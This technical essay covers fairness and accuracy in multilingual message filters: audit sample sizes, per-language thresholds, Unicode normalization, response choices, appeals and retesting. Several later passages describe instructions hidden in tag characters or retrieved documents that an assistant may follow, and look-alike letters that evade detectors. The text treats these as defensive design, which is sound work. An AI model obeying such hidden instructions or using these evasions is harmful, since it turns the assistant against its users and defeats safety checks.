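Comparing two languages takes more texts if their rates are close. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, provide a formula. For two groups of equal size with false positive rates p₁ and p₂, the number of legitimate texts needed in each is:

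n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants give a test at the 5% significance level an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, n is about 4,700. For 0.5% and 4%, it is about 280, although the formula is only approximate when so few flags are expected. A few hundred texts per language will therefore usually reveal a serious disparity, but not a small one. Collecting more English texts doesn't help much, because even with an unlimited supply the operator would need about 3,100 texts in X to tell 1% from 0.5%.

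Labeling 4,700 texts would take a speaker about 39 hours at 30 seconds each, but measuring false positives can require far fewer labels. If 99.9% of messages are legitimate, the operator can run the filter on 4,700 random messages and have speakers label only those it flags, perhaps 50 if it flags 1%. Mixing in some unflagged messages keeps the speakers from knowing which ones the filter flagged. This method can't measure recall, because most unflagged messages, including attacks the filter missed, go unlabeled.

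Setting a threshold for each language also takes labeled text. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, studied a model that sorts news in 16 African languages by topic and sends uncertain cases to a person. The model lists plausible topics for each article, and a shared threshold was meant to ensure that the list included the right topic 90% of the time. The threshold met that target on average, but the Somali lists included the right topic only 77.5% of the time. Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%, but they also raised the share of Somali articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 43%.

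Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. But *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested 51 languages with thresholds set from 83 labels per language to keep errors below 5%, and errors exceeded that limit 47% of the time. The results are compatible, because a method that is right on average will set the threshold too loosely in about half of individual cases. A threshold that worked in English also let errors exceed the limit in 12 of the 51 languages, and *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing warns users when this happens.

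A filter with a target false positive rate of 0.5% needs more labels than these classifiers did. Suppose the operator scores 199 legitimate messages in X and sets the threshold at the highest score. A new legitimate message has a 1 in 200 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the expected false positive rate is 0.5%. But the threshold depends on a single message, and the true rate will exceed 1.5% one time in 20.

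### Why error rates can't all be equal

Suppose the filter is worse at telling attacks from ordinary text in language X, so the operator can match the other languages on only one of the two rates:

| Threshold in X | False positive rate | Recall | False flags per day | Attacks missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recall as elsewhere | 4% | 80% | 400 | 2 |
| Same false positive rate as elsewhere | 0.5% | 35% | 50 | 6.5 |

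*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains why a better choice of threshold can't solve this. Each threshold gives one combination of false positive rate and recall, and these combinations form a curve for each language. Two languages can match on both rates only where their curves meet. If the curve for X lies below the other, the operator has to make the filter worse for the other language to match them, for instance by ignoring some flags at random. In this example, lowering recall to 35% in every language would let through about 445 more attacks a day without helping anyone who writes in X.

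The case for equal false positive rates is that a legitimate writer should have the same chance of getting through in any language. This matches Hardt and colleagues' "equal opportunity", which requires that people who deserve a good outcome receive it equally often in every group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, because they conflict with calibration whenever the groups have different base rates. If a score is calibrated, a score of 70% is right 70% of the time in every group.

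That objection has some merit for guard models. People living through a war may send more legitimate messages about weapons and banned groups, and these are harder to classify correctly, even with a good classifier. The objection has much less merit for character filters, because a non-joiner in Persian text is not evidence of whether the message is harmful.

Equal recall across languages matters because low recall in one language leaves its speakers less protected from scams and harassment. Attackers can also switch to that language to evade the filter.

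Even if both rates were equal, flags might not be equally reliable. If a fraction b of messages are attacks and a fraction c of flags are correct, then:

false positive rate = recall × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − c) / c]

Suppose 0.02% of messages in X are attacks, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. If the filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5% everywhere, about 3% of its flags in X would be correct, and about 14% elsewhere.

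*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing which rate to equalize based on the consequences of a mistake. Equal recall may matter most when a flag only leads to a second look, but equal false positive rates matter more when it leads to detention. A message filter can apply this principle by using a strict threshold for blocking, with a limit on false positives in every language, and a looser threshold for review, with a recall target.

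The strict threshold reduces false positives but also lowers recall. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) set limits on false positives for several phishing detectors. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the detector, the false positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8% and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. An operator would have to measure this trade-off again in each language.

### Block, warn, review or log

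Blocking is the only one of these responses that reliably stops an attack at once, but it also does the most harm when the filter is wrong. Automatic blocking would be hard to defend in language X, where the filter raises 50 false flags for every attack it catches.

A warning lets the user decide whether to continue. It works when the person who sees it is the potential victim, such as someone about to open a suspicious link, but an attacker will ignore it. It also has to be in a language the user can read.

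Review reduces false positives if the reviewers know the language. At two minutes per flag, the 408 daily flags in X would take 13.6 hours, or nearly two full-time reviewers. The other languages would need 24 reviewers. X would therefore need about 7% of the review time but has only 1% of the messages, so a budget based on message volume would give it too few reviewers.

Tonneau and colleagues' findings support having a machine rank messages and letting people decide what to do with them. No threshold gave their hate-speech classifiers both high recall and a high share of correct flags. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers who start with the highest-scoring tweets find much of the hate quickly. In a simulation, about 1,000 moderators greatly reduced exposure to hate in German, but a similar reduction in Arabic required at least ten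 times as many.

Logging what a new rule would flag, without blocking anything, is a good way to test it. The operator can check the results in each language before enforcing the rule. But logging alone doesn't protect anyone, and logs of private messages are sensitive. In a small language community, a few details may identify the writer.

The choice also depends on what kind of text the filter has flagged.

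| Text | Harm from a false flag | Harm from a missed attack | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | Small, since the user can pick another | Someone impersonates another user | Reject it at sign-up and show the character that caused the problem |
| Link | Small, if the reader can still open it | A reader enters a password on a fake site | Warn the reader and show the true address |
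| Chat message | Large, since the user gets no answer | The model may give an unsafe answer | Pass it if only the characters are unusual; block or review it if the meaning looks harmful |
| Retrieved document | Moderate, since the user loses information | An assistant may follow hidden instructions | Remove hidden text, tell the user and limit what the assistant can do |

Usernames are identifiers, so Unicode's restriction levels suit them. The filter should never fold characters in a link that it passes on, because changing a letter changes the destination. Retrieved documents, such as web pages and emails, need extra care because the user usually didn't write them and can't see anything hidden in them. An assistant can do less damage if it can only summarize a suspicious email and not also delete the inbox.

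### Keeping the original and checking a copy

These steps let the filter look for disguises without damaging what people wrote:

1. Store the message exactly as it arrived.
2. Prepare the version for the model. Leave the original as it is except for hidden characters that have no legitimate use where they appear, such as tag characters outside a valid flag. Keep joiners and non-joiners that fit the context rules.
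3. Identify the language and script of each part of the message, with "unknown" as a possible result.
4. Make a separate copy for detection. Delete its invisible characters, apply NFC and then fold look-alikes. Treat the keyword list in the same way.
5. Compare the copy with the keyword list, and run the script rules and the guard model on the version for the model.
6. If a keyword appears only in the copy, check the neighboring words before acting.
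7. Choose a response, and record the rule, the language and the version that triggered it.

Running a filter on a normalized copy of a text can restore much of the detection lost to obfuscation. *NormDetect* (2026) tested a detector of machine-generated text that caught 75.5% of unedited documents but only 4.2% of documents with look-alike letters. Scoring normalized copies raised the lower rate to 56.3%. The detector flagged seven of 7,521 human-written documents both with and without normalization. *NormDetect* also warns that a fixed look-alike table rewrites characters in people's links, code and names.

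*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents that checks even more versions of each input. It compares 93 patterns with four versions, including the original and a normalized copy, so an attack that survives in any of them can trigger a match. But each extra version can add false positives and never removes them, because it gives every pattern another chance to match harmless text.

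The main risk of keeping two versions is that the filter checks one text and the model receives another. If a filter deletes tag characters from the detection copy but not from the model's version, the check finds nothing and the model still receives any instruction hidden in them. Step 2 therefore removes these characters from the model's version too, and the guard model should read exactly that version. The filter should also flag long hidden messages separately.

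The model also receives unexamined text if the service changes the message after the check, for example by translating or decoding it. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating transformed text as untrusted until the system has classified it again.

### Three messages through two filters

A deliberately crude filter shows the difference most clearly. Like *DeBERTa-ConPara*, it folds look-alike characters, strips combining marks and deletes format characters. It then blocks any message that contains a mixed-script word or a listed phrase, and sends the model the cleaned text of the rest. The careful filter follows the seven steps and tests scripts word by word.

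The Persian sentence نامه‌ای برای آقای کریمی دارم means "I have a letter for Mr. Karimi". The crude filter deletes the non-joiner, so "a letter" becomes "names of". It also splits آ, the first letter of the word for "Mr.", into a plain alef and a combining mark, then removes the mark. The message passes, but the model receives a damaged sentence and the user doesn't know. The careful filter keeps the non-joiner because the letters on both sides normally connect, and the model receives the sentence as written.

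The message Не могу скачать PDF, deadline завтра ("I can't download the PDF, the deadline is tomorrow") combines Russian and English, but each word uses a single script. The crude filter's folding replaces some letters in могу, скачать and завтра with Latin ones, and the filter then blocks the message for mixing scripts. If its table includes capitals, it also turns Не ("not") into the English word "He". The careful filter folds only a copy, finds no listed phrase in it, and lets the original through.

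An example of disguised English is "Get frее crypto now", with two Cyrillic letters in "frее", posted on a service that blocks the scam phrase "free crypto". Both filters find the phrase after folding. The careful filter then checks the context. Two Cyrillic letters at the end of an English word in an English sentence are unlikely to be innocent, so it can block the message or send it to review.

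NFKC alone would have missed this disguise. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports tests of an AI-text detector in which look-alike letters helped 41% of machine-written texts escape detection. NFKC left that figure unchanged, while folding cut it to 2%.

### Appeals in the user's language

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the user knows about it and can explain it. The notice telling the user that a message was blocked should therefore be in the language of that message and, unless this would help an attacker, identify the rule and the word or character that triggered it. Someone who reads the dialect should review the appeal, and a successful appeal should also cancel any penalty on the account. The appeal form must not use the filter that blocked the message, or it may block the explanation too.

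Successful appeals also provide evidence about the filter. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, treats them as a minimum count of wrongful removals. If a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals, and the reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised to keep errors below 3% would have missed its target, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative.

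But few appeals don't mean few errors. In the example, 98% of the flags in language X are wrong. If the service blocked all those messages and only one writer in ten appealed, the record could show an error rate of at most 10%. Agarwal and colleagues note that this method gives less protection to groups that appeal less, and that it can't show whether a system discriminates. People also can't appeal against silent changes to their text. Nobody seems to have measured how much more often people appeal, or succeed, when they can appeal in their own language.

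The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms contest moderation decisions. According to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, users contested about 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. The act also requires some platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation for each official EU language. That covers Greek and Bulgarian, but not Arabic, Russian or Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak. The rules don't define accuracy precisely, so a platform could calculate it from appeals alone, and could then improve its figures by granting fewer of them.

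### Retesting after updates

Operators should repeat the audit whenever the look-alike table, tokenizer, guard model, chatbot or keyword lists change, including through a routine library update.

Rechecking a filter after an update takes fairly little work if the operator keeps a fixed set of legitimate texts in each language. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same texts and lists every text that the new version flags, alters or answers differently. Because the texts are identical, even a small set can reveal a systematic fault. If an update makes the filter rewrite the danda at the end of Hindi sentences, 50 ordinary Hindi messages will show it. New scoring or guard models also need new thresholds, since the same score may no longer mean the same thing.

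The fixed set will gradually stop resembling what people write, so the operator also needs fresh samples. Vangala and Vangala showed how much such differences can matter by setting thresholds on one published part of a collection of African-language tweets and testing them on another. In Moroccan Arabic, the model's list of plausible labels included the right one only 80% of the time, instead of the intended 90%. When they mixed the two parts and split them at random, the figure reached 90%.
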